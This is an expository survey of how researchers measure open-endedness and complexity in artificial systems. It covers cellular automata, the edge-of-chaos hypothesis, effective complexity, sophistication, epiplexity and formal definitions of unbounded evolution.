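# Measuring open-endedness in artificial systems: novelty, effective complexity and the edge-of-chaos hypothesis

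## Background: open-endedness, complexity, order and chaos

Open-endedness is a system's continuing production of novelty. On many accounts, the things it produces must also grow more complex. In a system that evolves by variation and selection, this property is called open-ended evolution. The subject belongs mainly to artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software, robots and chemistry. The standard example is the Earth's biosphere, which has produced new organisms for some four billion years with no visible sign of stopping. Researchers often discuss open-endedness together with the edge-of-chaos hypothesis, which holds that systems compute or adapt best near the boundary between ordered and chaotic behaviour, or move there by themselves.

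Most simulated worlds are inventive for a while and then stall. Tierra, built around 1990, is the best-known case: a world of self-replicating computer programs that compete for memory and processor time. Taylor, Bedau and colleagues, in *Open-Ended Evolution*, the report of a 2015 workshop in York, note that each Tierra run eventually reached a state in which only selectively neutral variants still appeared. *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution* (2018) describes the same trouble as diminishing returns on further processing. Little had changed by March 2026, when de Pinho and Sinapayen (2026), in *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, wrote that no artificial life system seems to have reached the biosphere's level. They ran their own world of moving, feeding and mutating agents 20 times, for two million steps each. In eight runs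 the accumulated lifetimes of the genes in use kept growing. Once they subtracted what chance alone would have kept alive, no run showed sustained growth. (They judged the curves by eye.)

Researchers want a measure that keeps rising for the biosphere and levels off for Tierra. No such measure can be conclusive, because a finite record cannot prove that a quantity grows without limit. Taylor and colleagues suggest fitting bounded and unbounded curves to the data and seeing which fits better. In a long-running laboratory experiment on the bacterium *E. coli*, for instance, an unbounded power law best describes the gains in fitness. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) makes a similarly practical case for life itself, calling it "effectively open-ended" because the space of possible organisms is too large to exhaust on geological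 timescales. Some participants at York inferred that simulations might need only more time and bigger worlds, while others thought that some enabling condition was missing.

### Hallmarks and types

The York workshop distinguished the observable hallmarks of open-ended evolution from the mechanisms that might cause them. In *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution*, Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024) report considerable agreement on the hallmarks but much less on the mechanisms.

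The York list of hallmarks has two main headings, ongoing adaptive novelty and ongoing growth of complexity. Emily Dolson, one of the speakers, asked instead what barriers might keep a system from being open-ended. She and her colleagues had proposed four, each stated as an amount expected over an interval of time. Change potential is how much the make-up of the population should shift. Novelty potential is how many entirely new strategies should arise, complexity potential is how far the greatest individual complexity should rise, and ecosystem potential is how much meaningful diversity should increase. The four are not independent, because a population that never changes cannot produce anything new, and without new strategies neither complexity nor diversity can keep growing. Dolson's group was considering a fifth barrier, the potential for major transitions, which is also a hallmark on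 the York list. In a major transition, entities that once reproduced separately become parts of a larger whole that reproduces as a unit, as cells did in animals and plants.

Some of the hallmarks of open-endedness are easy to produce. If selection favours longer bit strings, they will keep getting longer, and each extra bit counts as a new adaptation. In *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019) discuss a deliberately simple model by Arend Hintze that generates different entities forever, all statistically very similar. They therefore include the word "interesting" in their classification, and admit that it is vague and subjective.

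That classification, named after a 2018 workshop in Tokyo, is now the usual one. Type 1 is the ongoing generation of interesting new kinds of entities and interactions. Type 2 is the ongoing evolution of evolvability, in which the capacity to produce useful variation keeps evolving. Type 3 is the ongoing generation of major transitions. The original list has a fourth type, semantic evolution, in which the meanings of elements such as tags or keywords keep shifting. Packard and colleagues allow that it may be a special case of type 1.

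Most attempts at measurement aim at type 1. In *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution*, Channon argues that a self-contained system, one without continuing input from nature or people, could hardly reach the other types without type 1. He replaces "interesting" with a criterion that makes new kinds of entities countable. A new kind qualifies if it contains a component, such as a gene, whose persistence exceeds a threshold meant to exclude components that persist by chance. When he wrote, only one self-contained artificial system, his own Geb, had shown unbounded evolution by that standard. He concedes that observers soon find it hard to see what Geb's agents have evolved to do.

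To count components, an experimenter has to decide beforehand what to count, but an open-ended system by definition produces things nobody listed. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of simulated societies of language-model agents, traces much of the disagreement over definitions to this problem.

### Cellular automata, Boolean networks and the Lyapunov exponent

Much of the theory comes from worlds far simpler than Tierra. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each updated in discrete steps by one rule that reads only the cell's neighbourhood. In the smallest interesting case the grid is a single row, each cell is 0 or 1, and the neighbourhood is the cell with its left and right neighbours. Three cells have eight possible patterns, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such rules, the "elementary" ones. Here is a rule by which each cell adopts the majority value of its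 neighbourhood:

| Neighbourhood | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the middle cell | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rule is called 232 because the bottom row, read as a binary number, is 232. If eight cells joined in a ring start at 01101000, one step of rule 232 changes them to 01110000, and they stay that way in every later step.

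Stephen Wolfram sorted the behaviour of cellular automata into four classes:

- Class 1: every start leads to the same uniform pattern. Under rule 0 all cells are 0 after one step.
- Class 2: the row settles into a fixed or briefly repeating pattern that depends on the start, as under rule 232.
- Class 3: the pattern stays apparently unpredictable, as under rule 30.
- Class 4: localised structures form, sometimes last a long time, and may travel and collide, as under rule 110.

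Wolfram's classes are not precisely defined. Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield (1993) point out in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos* that he gave no rigorous definition of class 4. They also note that every rule on a finite row must eventually repeat itself, because L cells have only 2ᴸ configurations. A row of eight cells, for example, must return to an earlier state within 256 steps. Class 2 therefore means cycles much shorter than 2ᴸ steps.

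A random Boolean network is a set of on/off nodes with random update rules, wired at random instead of arranged in a grid. K is the average number of inputs per node. In one network of three nodes with two inputs each, A turns on if B and C are both on, B turns on if A or C is on, and C turns on if exactly one of A and B is on. Written in the order ABC, the state 000 does not change. The state 100 leads to 011, then 111, 110 and 010, after which the network alternates between 010 and 001. All seven states other than 000 end in this two-state cycle. The cycle and the fixed state 000 are the network's attractors, which are states or cycles of states that a system settles into and stays in unless disturbed. Stuart Kauffman introduced such networks in 1969 as models of gene regulation. With few inputs per node they tend to freeze, and with many they tend to behave chaotically. In large networks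 with unbiased random rules, the boundary is at K = 2.

The Lyapunov exponent gives "frozen" and "chaotic" a precise meaning for systems whose state varies continuously. It is the average exponential rate at which two nearly identical states move apart or together. If they start a tiny distance d₀ apart, their distance after t steps is about d₀·e^(Λt), where Λ is the exponent. A positive exponent means chaos. For example, if a number between 0 and 1 doubles at each step and drops its integer part, starting values of 0.1 and 0.1001 are about 0.1 apart after ten steps. The exponent is ln 2, or roughly 0.69. If the number halves at each step instead, the exponent is about −0.69 and differences die out. The edge of chaos is the boundary where the largest exponent is about zero.

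A Lyapunov exponent of zero does not guarantee rich behaviour, however. If a system adds 0.3 to the number at each step, again dropping the whole part, two starting points stay the same distance apart forever. The exponent is zero, but the system only repeats a cycle. The definition also does not apply directly to cellular automata, because their cells cannot differ by a tiny amount. Researchers instead flip a cell and track how fast the difference spreads, a quantity that Mitchell and colleagues call analogous to the Lyapunov exponent but not the same.

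### Why entropy and compressed size are not enough

One way to measure the products of such a world is by the information in them. Shannon entropy is the average number of bits needed to encode a draw from a distribution: H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of outcome i. It is highest when all outcomes are equally likely. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47.

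The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. This definition applies to a single object and doesn't involve probabilities. For example, a string of a million symbols that repeats "01" has a very low Kolmogorov complexity, because a one-line program can print it. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string, but a compressor such as gzip gives an upper bound, because the compressed file and the decompression program together form a program that outputs the original. This bound can be very loose. Ordinary compressors can't shorten the binary digits of π, for instance, even though a short program generates them.

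Compare three strings of a million binary symbols, or 125,000 bytes.

| String | Opening symbols | Entropy of single symbols | Approximate size after compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered: "01" repeated | 010101010101010101010101 | 1 bit | under 1,000 bytes |
| Random: coin tosses | 110100011101001011100010 | about 1 bit | 125,000 bytes |
| Structured: an English text in standard character codes | 010101000110100001100101 | just under 1 bit | 30,000 to 45,000 bytes |

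Single-symbol entropy barely distinguishes the three strings, since each is about half zeros and half ones. Entropy over longer blocks does separate them, but like compressed size, it ranks the coin tosses highest and the text in the middle, even though most people would call the text the most interesting. A middle score does not reliably identify interesting strings either, because 300,000 coin tosses followed by 700,000 zeros compress to about the same size as the text but contain nothing to read.

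Mitchell, Crutchfield and Hraber, in *Dynamics, Computation, and the "Edge of Chaos"*, explain the pattern in terms of memory. A process that repeats needs only enough memory to hold one period, and an ideal random process needs none, because each outcome is independent of the earlier ones. Processes that mix stored patterns with chance are harder to describe statistically than either. Several measures are meant to capture this mix, including effective complexity, the length of a description of an object's regularities without its random detail.

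### Two claims about the edge of chaos

According to Teuscher's *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos* (2022), the phrase "edge of chaos" was coined in the late 1980s by Norman Packard, later the first author of the Tokyo overview. The phrase spread through Packard's 1988 report on evolving cellular automata and Langton's *Computation at the Edge of Chaos* (1990), a survey of how randomly drawn automata behave.

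Langton reasoned that any computation requires a system to store and transmit information. Storage requires some local states to last, and transmission requires changes that can travel and modify what is stored. Changes do not travel in an ordered system, while in a chaotic one they travel so readily that the information soon decays into noise. He therefore argued that a system can meet both requirements only near the transition between order and chaos, though he called his broader interpretation a conjecture.

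The edge-of-chaos hypothesis combines two claims. The performance claim is that systems compute or learn best at the edge of chaos. The settling claim is that evolution or learning moves systems to the edge of chaos and keeps them there. Mitchell and colleagues list versions of both as separate hypotheses, which Packard had meant to test with a single experiment. Kauffman stated the settling claim most boldly in *The Sciences of Complexity and Origins of Order*: "Complex adaptive systems achieve, in a lawlike way, the edge of chaos." His evidence there is weaker than that statement, since he places the gene networks of mice, ferns and flies in the ordered regime, near the edge.

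The performance claim and the settling claim need separate tests, because either could be true without the other. To test the performance claim, an experimenter holds systems at many settings, from deep order to full chaos, and scores each on a task. To test the settling claim, the experimenter lets systems change and records where they end up from different starting points. Even if scores peak at the boundary, evolution may never get there, because the way there leads through worse designs or because selection rewards something else. Systems may also drift to the boundary for reasons unrelated to performance. In the physicist Per Bak's model of a sandpile, grains dropped one at a time bring the pile to a critical state, even though the pile performs no task.

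People nevertheless usually argue from the first claim to the second. In his notebook entry *The Edge of Chaos*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi summarises the common argument that systems adapt and process information best at the edge, so natural selection should favour systems near it. Another version assumes an inherent drive towards the edge. Shalizi rejects the inference from information processing to natural selection, because selection acts on what helps an organism survive and reproduce. A bacterium gains from digesting lactose when it has no other food, however information flows in its gene network.

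The same reasoning, applied to novelty, links the edge of chaos to open-endedness. Nothing new can appear in a frozen system, while new structures in a chaotic system appear constantly but break up before anything can build on them. Langton made this connection himself. He started from John von Neumann's remark that automata below a critical level of complexity can build only simpler automata. He then added an upper limit, beyond which construction also degenerates, and placed the "open ended" range between the two limits, near the transition.

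Langton's evidence for the edge-of-chaos hypothesis consists largely of long transients, the stretches of changing behaviour before an automaton settles, so it does not show unending novelty. Packard and colleagues report Steen Rasmussen and Paolo Sibani's distinction between evolution that optimises within a given space of possibilities and evolution that enlarges the space. A cellular automaton on a ring of L two-state cells cannot enlarge its space, because it has the same 2ᴸ possible configurations at every step, wherever it lies between order and chaos.

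## What a measure of complexity should count

Shannon entropy and compressed size are both higher for coin tosses than for English text, because they count every bit needed to reproduce an object, whether or not the bit belongs to a pattern. In the 1990s the physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed effective complexity, which counts only the bits that describe the object's regularities. Applying it requires deciding which of the object's features are regular and which are accidental. Gell-Mann and Lloyd do this by treating the object as a typical member of a family of similar objects. The description of the family contains the regularities, and the remaining information needed to single out the object is accidental.

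### Effective complexity step by step

In *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008) turned the proposal into a formal definition for binary strings. They replace the family with an ensemble, a probability distribution over strings, and compare it to a scientist's theory of where the data came from. Each ensemble E has an entropy H(E) and a description length K(E), the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. (K here is Kolmogorov complexity, not the inputs of a Boolean network.) A good theory keeps both numbers low. The theory that every string is equally likely has a very short description, but its entropy is as high as possible.

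For a string x, the calculation has four steps:

1. Keep the ensembles for which x is typical, meaning that its probability is not much below 2^(−H(E)), the probability of an ordinary outcome.
2. For each of them, add K(E) and H(E). The sum is the ensemble's total information. It cannot fall much below K(x), because describing the ensemble and then picking out x is one way of describing x.
3. Discard every ensemble whose total exceeds K(x) + Δ, where Δ is a fixed tolerance.
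4. Among the ensembles that remain, find the one with the shortest description. Its K(E) is the effective complexity of x.

Consider three strings, each a million symbols long: all ones, coin tosses, and "01" repeated with 100,000 symbols flipped at random positions. The figures below are rounded and leave out the fixed overhead of the programming language. Writing the number one million takes about 20 bits.

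| String | Candidate ensemble | K(E) | H(E) | Total | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ones | this string alone | 20 | 0 | 20 | shortest description |
| All ones | all strings of this length | 20 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,020 | total too high |
| Coin tosses | this string alone | 1,000,020 | 0 | 1,000,020 | allowed, but long |
| Coin tosses | all strings of this length | 20 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,020 | shortest description |
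| Noisy "01" | this string alone | 469,000 | 0 | 469,000 | allowed, but long |
| Noisy "01" | "01" repeated, any 100,000 symbols flipped | 40 | 469,000 | 469,000 | shortest description |
| Noisy "01" | all strings of this length | 20 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,020 | total too high |

The all-ones string and the coin tosses each score about 20 bits, the number needed to state their length. The noisy pattern scores about 40 bits, which describe its length, the pattern and the number of flips. The measure counts the other 469,000 bits, which are noise, as entropy and excludes them.

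Replacing "01" with a motif of 10,000 coin tosses, repeated 100 times and then flipped in the same way, hardly raises the score. The ensemble still has a short description: "some random motif of 10,000 symbols, repeated 100 times, with 100,000 flips". Its entropy is 10,000 bits higher, but so is the Kolmogorov complexity of the string, so the ensemble stays within the tolerance. A long description adds to the score only if no simple random process could have supplied it.

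Effective complexity still depends on the investigator's choices. Jain and Wadia (2019), in *The Science of Murray Gell-Mann*, note that any value is relative to the ensemble that the "eye of the beholder" selects, and that Gell-Mann and Lloyd's minimisation is a way of singling out one ensemble. Ay and colleagues also let an investigator restrict the ensembles. For example, a physicist who thinks a physical constant's value needs explaining will reject theories that leave it to chance, and will usually get a higher effective complexity. The result also depends on the tolerance Δ, since every string becomes effectively simple if Δ is large enough.

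### Theorems on simple, complex and deep strings

Ay and colleagues proved that the result for coin tosses is general. A string of n symbols has an effective complexity of at most about log₂ n if no program can shorten it by more than a few bits. Most strings are incompressible in this sense, so most are effectively simple.

Ay and colleagues showed that for every length n, some string has an effective complexity close to n. When the typicality condition is strict, the shortfall is only of order log n. Their proof relies on an earlier result by Gács, Tromp and Vitányi that some strings are not typical of any set with a short description.

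Their main theorem links effective complexity to logical depth, which Charles Bennett introduced in 1988 as a measure of computing time. The logical depth of a string is the running time of the fastest program that outputs it and is at most z bits longer than the shortest such program. The extra z bits are allowed because a slightly longer program may run much faster. A string of coin tosses is shallow, since a program can just list them, and so is a repeated "01". *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with much more structure, the string of 2ⁿ − 1 bits that records which programs shorter than n bits eventually halt. Its Kolmogorov complexity is only about n, but no general algorithm can decide which programs halt.

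The theorem's threshold is roughly the number of bits needed to write down the string's Kolmogorov complexity. For a string of a million symbols, that is at most about 20 bits, plus constants. Above the threshold, and under a mild technical condition, the string's depth must exceed, for example, a tower of exponents whose height is the string's Kolmogorov complexity. Below the threshold, depth can be as small as the time it takes to print the string.

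The proof starts by supposing that a nearly shortest program outputs x within a modest time limit. Stating the limits on length and time is enough to describe the ensemble of all strings that have a program this short and this fast. The string x is typical of this ensemble, and the ensemble's total information is close to K(x), so the effective complexity of x must be small.

### Sophistication, and how far the three notions agree

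Sophistication also splits a string x into structure and detail, but it describes the structure with a program instead of an ensemble. The idea goes back to Kolmogorov in the 1970s. In the version that Antunes and colleagues use, a program p must halt on every input and output x when given some data d, and the combined length of p and d may exceed the Kolmogorov complexity of x by at most c bits. The sophistication of x is the length of the shortest such p. For a string of coin tosses, p only needs to copy its input, so sophistication is close to zero.

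Sophistication is a length and logical depth is a time, so comparing them requires a common scale. Antunes and colleagues convert a running time t into the length of the shortest program that halts but runs for at least t steps. Short programs can run for an extremely long time before halting, so even very long times convert to modest lengths. On this scale, sophistication and depth agree within a constant multiple of log n, provided that their tolerances may shift by a similar amount. Effective complexity agrees with them in the same sense. Bédard (2020), in *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication*, found that sophistication and depth no longer agree in this way when the computer receives extra information that helps it solve the halting problem.

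This agreement is evidence that the definitions capture something real, but it does not make them usable, because none of the three quantities is computable. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) add in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that nobody can even prove that a particular string is highly sophisticated. Gregory Chaitin proved that any formal system has a limit, typically no more than a few thousand bits, beyond which it cannot prove a lower bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of any specific string, and this limit also applies to sophistication.

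Sophistication is also unstable. Antunes and colleagues proved that for some strings, raising the tolerance by an amount that does not depend on the string's length lowers sophistication by three quarters of that length. They conclude that a string's sophistication is a function of the tolerance and not a single number.

### Statistical complexity

James Crutchfield and Karl Young proposed a different measure, statistical complexity, which can be estimated from data. It applies to a process that produces symbols over time, and it measures how much information about the past one must remember to predict the future as well as possible. They group all pasts that imply the same probabilities for the future. Each group is a causal state, and the statistical complexity is the Shannon entropy of the causal states.

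A sequence of coin tosses has one causal state, so its statistical complexity is zero. A sequence that repeats with period p has p causal states, one for each phase, so its statistical complexity is log₂ p bits, or 1 bit for a repeating "01". A process that tosses a coin after every 1 but always follows a 0 with a 1 has two causal states, because only the last symbol affects what comes next. The last symbol is 1 with probability 2/3, so the statistical complexity is about 0.92 bits.

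In *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science*, Shalizi considers this measure the most satisfactory because it is a property of the process itself, however one describes it, and because researchers have calculated it for real systems, such as fluctuations in the Earth's magnetic field. It also extends to cellular automata, where each cell has its own causal states and the measure is the amount of information about a cell's past that is relevant to its future. Shalizi reports that a rise in the measure over time matches intuitive notions of self-organisation.

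The measure has two weaknesses when applied to open-endedness. A cycle of period p scores log p, so a long enough cycle can reach any score. Estimating the causal states also requires the same pasts to recur often enough to count what follows them, whereas an open-ended world should keep producing new situations. Shalizi's notebook entry *Complexity Measures* warns more generally that information-theoretic measures, although computable in principle, can be very hard to calculate reliably for experimental systems.

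### Why a simulated world looks simple

Most simulated worlds are deterministic. Even worlds that use random numbers usually take them from a pseudorandom generator, a program that computes a long sequence from a short seed. The state at step t then follows from the rule, the starting state (including any seed) and the number t. A program that contains these three items can rerun the world and print the state, so

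K(state at step t) ≤ K(rule) + K(start) + K(t) + constant.

Only the K(t) term changes as the world runs, and it is at most log t + 2 log log t plus a constant. After a million steps, log t is about 20 bits, and doubling the run adds one bit. A world that only counts its own steps has the same growth. The bound also applies to the entire history up to step t, because the same program can print every state along the way.

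Effective complexity exceeds Kolmogorov complexity by no more than the tolerance Δ, so the bound applies to it too. Truly random numbers would push Kolmogorov complexity past the bound, but only by adding noise. Effective complexity would stay low, because "Run this rule for t steps with random inputs" would still be a short description of an ensemble in which the state is typical. The biosphere's effective complexity might also be low, since Finzi and colleagues allow that a program simulating the basic laws of physics might describe natural data very compactly, given an impossible amount of computation.

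These measures cannot distinguish a rich simulated world from a dull one, because they assume an observer with unlimited time who can always rerun the world. Researchers usually solve this by limiting the observer. The observer is a file compressor in the "coffee automaton" of Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette and in high-order entropy, and a system that learns to predict in definitions based on novelty and learnability. An observer who cannot simulate a million steps must describe the outcome in some other way, for example by listing the kinds of moving structure and what happens when they collide, and that description can be much longer than the rule.

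### Epiplexity: structure for an observer with limited time

Finzi and colleagues built the time limit into the definition itself in January 2026. They call their measure epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". Let X be a random variable whose values are strings of n bits, such as a dataset drawn from some source. Let T be a limit on running time. Consider every program P that can, within T steps, both generate strings and compute the probability it assigns to any given string. P* is the program that minimises

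|P| + E[log 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the other term is the average number of bits needed to encode X with its help. The epiplexity of X is the length of P*. The remaining term, evaluated for P*, is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to this observer.

Like effective complexity, epiplexity divides a total description into a model and the randomness left over, and counts only the model. The time limit changes the result for pseudorandom numbers. Suppose a secure generator stretches a seed of k bits to n bits. The Shannon entropy of the output is k, because only the seed is uncertain. But Finzi and colleagues proved that for an observer limited to polynomial time, the time-bounded entropy is almost n and the epiplexity is almost constant, so the output looks random to that observer, with nothing to learn.

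At the other end of the scale, Finzi and colleagues proved that some sources have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as log n. The proof relies on a standard assumption in cryptography, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. They call this a very modest amount of structure, far less than measurements on some natural data suggest.

Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate the measure with neural networks. They measure the information a network absorbs during training, because counting the bits in its weights would greatly overstate what it has learned. Their quicker method, prequential coding, takes the area between the loss curve and its final level. If a model's loss averages half a bit per token above the final loss over a million tokens, the estimate is 500,000 bits. The area is small for random data, where the loss never falls, and for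 very simple data, where it falls at once. The method is a heuristic, because it subtracts one upper bound from another and does not guarantee that the implied program runs within the time limit.

A more rigorous method, requential coding, trains a student network on synthetic data from a teacher network. At each step it counts roughly how many extra bits are needed to encode the teacher's output using the student's predictions instead of the teacher's. The sum is the length of an explicit code for the student, with a known running time. Requential coding takes two to ten times as long as prequential coding. Prequential estimates are typically several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank datasets alike. With either method, the experimenter has to search for the model size and amount of training data that give the shortest total description within the computing budget.

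The experiments closest to open-endedness use elementary cellular automata. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps, given its random starting state.

| Rule | Wolfram class | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 | low | low | falls quickly, then levels off |
| 30 | 3 | high | low | does not fall |
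| 54 | 4 | medium | high | keeps falling slowly |

This ranking puts the structured case highest, which entropy and compressed size fail to do. However, the comparison includes only one rule from each class, so it does not show that epiplexity generally peaks between order and chaos.

Finzi and colleagues also ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells while withholding h of the starting cells from the model, which had to work out the missing bits from the output as it appeared. The computation needed for this grew exponentially with h, and epiplexity rose as the model began to make these inferences. The generating program stayed as short as before, so a predictor with limited time can need more structure than the process that produced its data.

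**Chess, text and images.** In another experiment, the models learned from records of chess games that gave the final position either after the moves or before them. Inferring the moves from the position is harder, and the position-first format had higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity. Models trained on that format later solved chess puzzles as well as those trained on the other, and were clearly better at judging which side had the advantage. Among natural datasets, web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images, in which over 99 per cent of the information was random. Finzi and colleagues caution that epiplexity measures how much structure a model acquires, not whether that structure is useful for a given task.

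### What depends on the observer

Changing the computing budget can reverse the result. Finzi and colleagues gave models increasing amounts of computation to predict rule 54. At first epiplexity rose, probably because the models learned more kinds of travelling structure and more of their collisions. Past a certain budget, a model that computed the intermediate states one by one became the better choice, and epiplexity dropped abruptly because such a model has little to learn beyond the short rule it applies repeatedly. Finzi and colleagues expect such drops to be rare for natural data, where the brute-force solution is infeasible, but it may be feasible in a simulated world.

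Prior knowledge has a similar effect. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to simulated market crises, points out that epiplexity can collapse if the learner receives the simulator's code. How the data is encoded also matters. When Finzi and colleagues used published scaling laws to estimate epiplexity for very large datasets, converting images into a more compact set of learned tokens raised the images' score considerably.

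Shalizi objected to an older measure of this kind, the length of the shortest description of the data with the help of a model. He argued that it depends on how one encodes the models and partly reflects "our ineptness as modelers" rather than the system. He added that a system has its organisation without needing to represent it. Finzi and colleagues regard dependence on an observer as essential, because without it pseudorandom output would not count as random and the products of a simple rule could never count as complex. Their position is hard to avoid for deterministic worlds, given the log t bound. But it means that epiplexity values are comparable only if the budget, the type of model and the encoding stay the same.

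The compute needed to estimate epiplexity also limits its use. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither way of estimating it naturally yields a low-compute signal for each batch of data that a learning system could follow by gradient descent.

The published experiments also measure fixed datasets rather than a world's continuing output. A collection of rule 54 runs has high epiplexity, but an observer will eventually learn little from further runs of the same kind. A test for open-endedness would have to compare successive stretches of a single history. Finzi and colleagues define a version of epiplexity conditional on a model the observer already has, which could measure the structure each new stretch adds, but they leave its use to later work.

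## Formal definitions of open-endedness and their limits

A complexity measure assigns a number to one object or dataset, but a definition of open-endedness has to specify how such numbers must behave as a system runs, or what to use instead. Verbal definitions usually leave this vague. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024) quotes several, including John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry's 1995 criterion that the possible types must far outnumber the individuals. A row of 300 two-state cells has more possible patterns than the observable universe has atoms, so it arguably meets this criterion even under rule 0, which sets every cell to 0 in one step.

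Three simple systems are useful for testing the formal definitions: a counter that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on forever, a source of fair coin tosses, and a closed finite computer. Hardly anyone would call the counter or the coin tosses open-ended. The finite computer matters because every simulated world runs on one. With N bits of memory and no input, it has 2ᴺ states, so it must eventually repeat itself.

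### Growth without limit, and the counter that achieves it

Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2018), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, treat a world as a program that computes the state Mₜ from a starting state and the time t. Given a complexity measure C, their basic definition requires that

for every time t there is a time t′ with C(Mₜ′) > C(Mₜ).

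Some other state always has a higher value of C than the current one. A counter meets this definition if C is Kolmogorov complexity. Only finitely many programs are shorter than a given length, so only finitely many objects have a complexity below a given level. A system that never repeats a state must therefore eventually exceed every level. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues prove that, for measures of this kind, a computable system meets the definition if and only if it produces infinitely many different states.

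Measured by Kolmogorov complexity, a deterministic simulated ecosystem that never repeats a state scores about the same as a counter. A program can compute the ecosystem's state at time t from t, so the state's complexity exceeds that of t by at most a constant and grows no faster than about log t. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues add the converse. Given the state, a program can rerun the world until that state appears and read off the time. The two complexities therefore differ by at most a constant, and the ecosystem's complexity rises as slowly and unevenly as the counter's.

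A tape that records one coin toss per step passes even more easily, because C grows by about one bit per step. It fails if C is sophistication, which counts only the structural part of a description. The finite computer fails under any measure, because it has only 2ᴺ states and so its score has a maximum.

Researchers disagree about what such trivial successes imply. Arend Hintze, whose simple model generates different but similar entities forever, concluded that the field should define complexity and diversity instead of pursuing open-endedness for its own sake. Taylor (2020) rejects that conclusion in *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)*. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) attributes the problem to a lack of selection, arguing that a program that enumerates every possibility carries almost no information because it rejects nothing.

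Hernández-Orozco and colleagues responded with a stronger definition, under which complexity must also not fall back far. For a sequence of states n₁, n₂, … and any i ≤ j,

C(nᵢ) ≤ C(nⱼ) + γ(j),

where γ(j) is the permitted drop. The difference C(nⱼ) − γ(j) must itself outgrow every bound, along every infinite subsequence. A counter fails, because it keeps returning to simple numbers. When it reaches 1,048,576, for instance, its Kolmogorov complexity is far below that of most numbers just before, since a very short program can compute 2²⁰.

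### Why stronger growth requires undecidability

Hernández-Orozco and colleagues call a state adapted if a program of at most ε bits can compute the environment from it. When the environment is a grid with food at one spot, for example, an organism is adapted if a short set of rules for reading its genome yields the food's coordinates. The group's main theorem covers systems that are adapted at infinitely many moments and in which the complexity of adapted states grows in the strong sense, as measured by sophistication or either of two related measures. For such a system, no algorithm can compute when those moments occur, or even list infinitely many of them.

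The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a program P could compute the time of the i-th adapted state for any number i. Most values of i are incompressible, and for those values, "run P on i, then run the world for that long" is close to the shortest description of the state. P and the world's rule contain all the structure in this description and have a fixed length, while i is random detail. The sophistication of these states therefore grows no faster than log log i, and sophistication keeps dropping back to low values along the sequence.

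For simulations, the theorem also implies that no deterministic program can meet the strong definition, by these measures, if all of its states count as adapted. The list of adapted moments would then be 1, 2, 3 and so on, which is computable. At best, some of its states could meet the definition, and no algorithm could select them.

The only system that Hernández-Orozco and colleagues show to pass the test is uncomputable, because running it requires a solution to the halting problem. It is a version of Gregory Chaitin's model of evolution, in which programs mutate towards ones that run ever longer before halting. They defend it by comparing the biosphere to a huge parallel computer, where an observer can see that a species has died out but can never be sure that a living one will keep adapting. This analogy is not evidence that the biosphere passes the test. They also conjecture that the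 theorem holds for every "adequate" complexity measure, but they have not yet defined the term, and they acknowledge that Charles Bennett's procedure for generating logically deep strings may be an exception.

### Outlasting an isolated system

Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2017), in *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*, start from finite systems. They divide a system into an "organism" and an "environment" that influences it, and compare the organism with isolated systems of the same size. An isolated row of w two-state cells must repeat itself within t_P = 2ʷ steps, its recurrence time. The organism is open-ended if it meets two conditions:

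- **Unbounded evolution:** the sequence of its states, or of its update rules, has a recurrence time t_r > t_P.
- **Innovation:** no isolated system, under any fixed rule and from any starting state, produces the same sequence of states.

Adams and colleagues tested organisms of three to seven cells whose update rule, one of the 256 elementary rules, could change at every step. They compared three ways of changing it. In the state-dependent version, the program flips the rule's output for each three-cell pattern in the organism that is at least as frequent there as in the environment. In one example, only the pattern 101 meets this condition, so rule 30 becomes rule 62. In the externally driven version, the program reads eight environment cells as the number of the next rule. In the random version, each of the rule's eight outputs flips with probability one half.

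The percentages of sampled runs that met both conditions were:

| Organism width | Isolated limit (steps) | State-dependent, environment of equal width | State-dependent, environment 2.5 times as wide | Externally driven | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.02 | 28.14 | 42.47 | 7.42 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.38 | 9.65 | 11.54 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.41 | 8.64 | 10.43 | 2.76 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.03 | 5.82 | 0.27 | 0.0052 |
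| 7 | 128 | 1.06 | 5.34 | 0.7 | 0.00047 |

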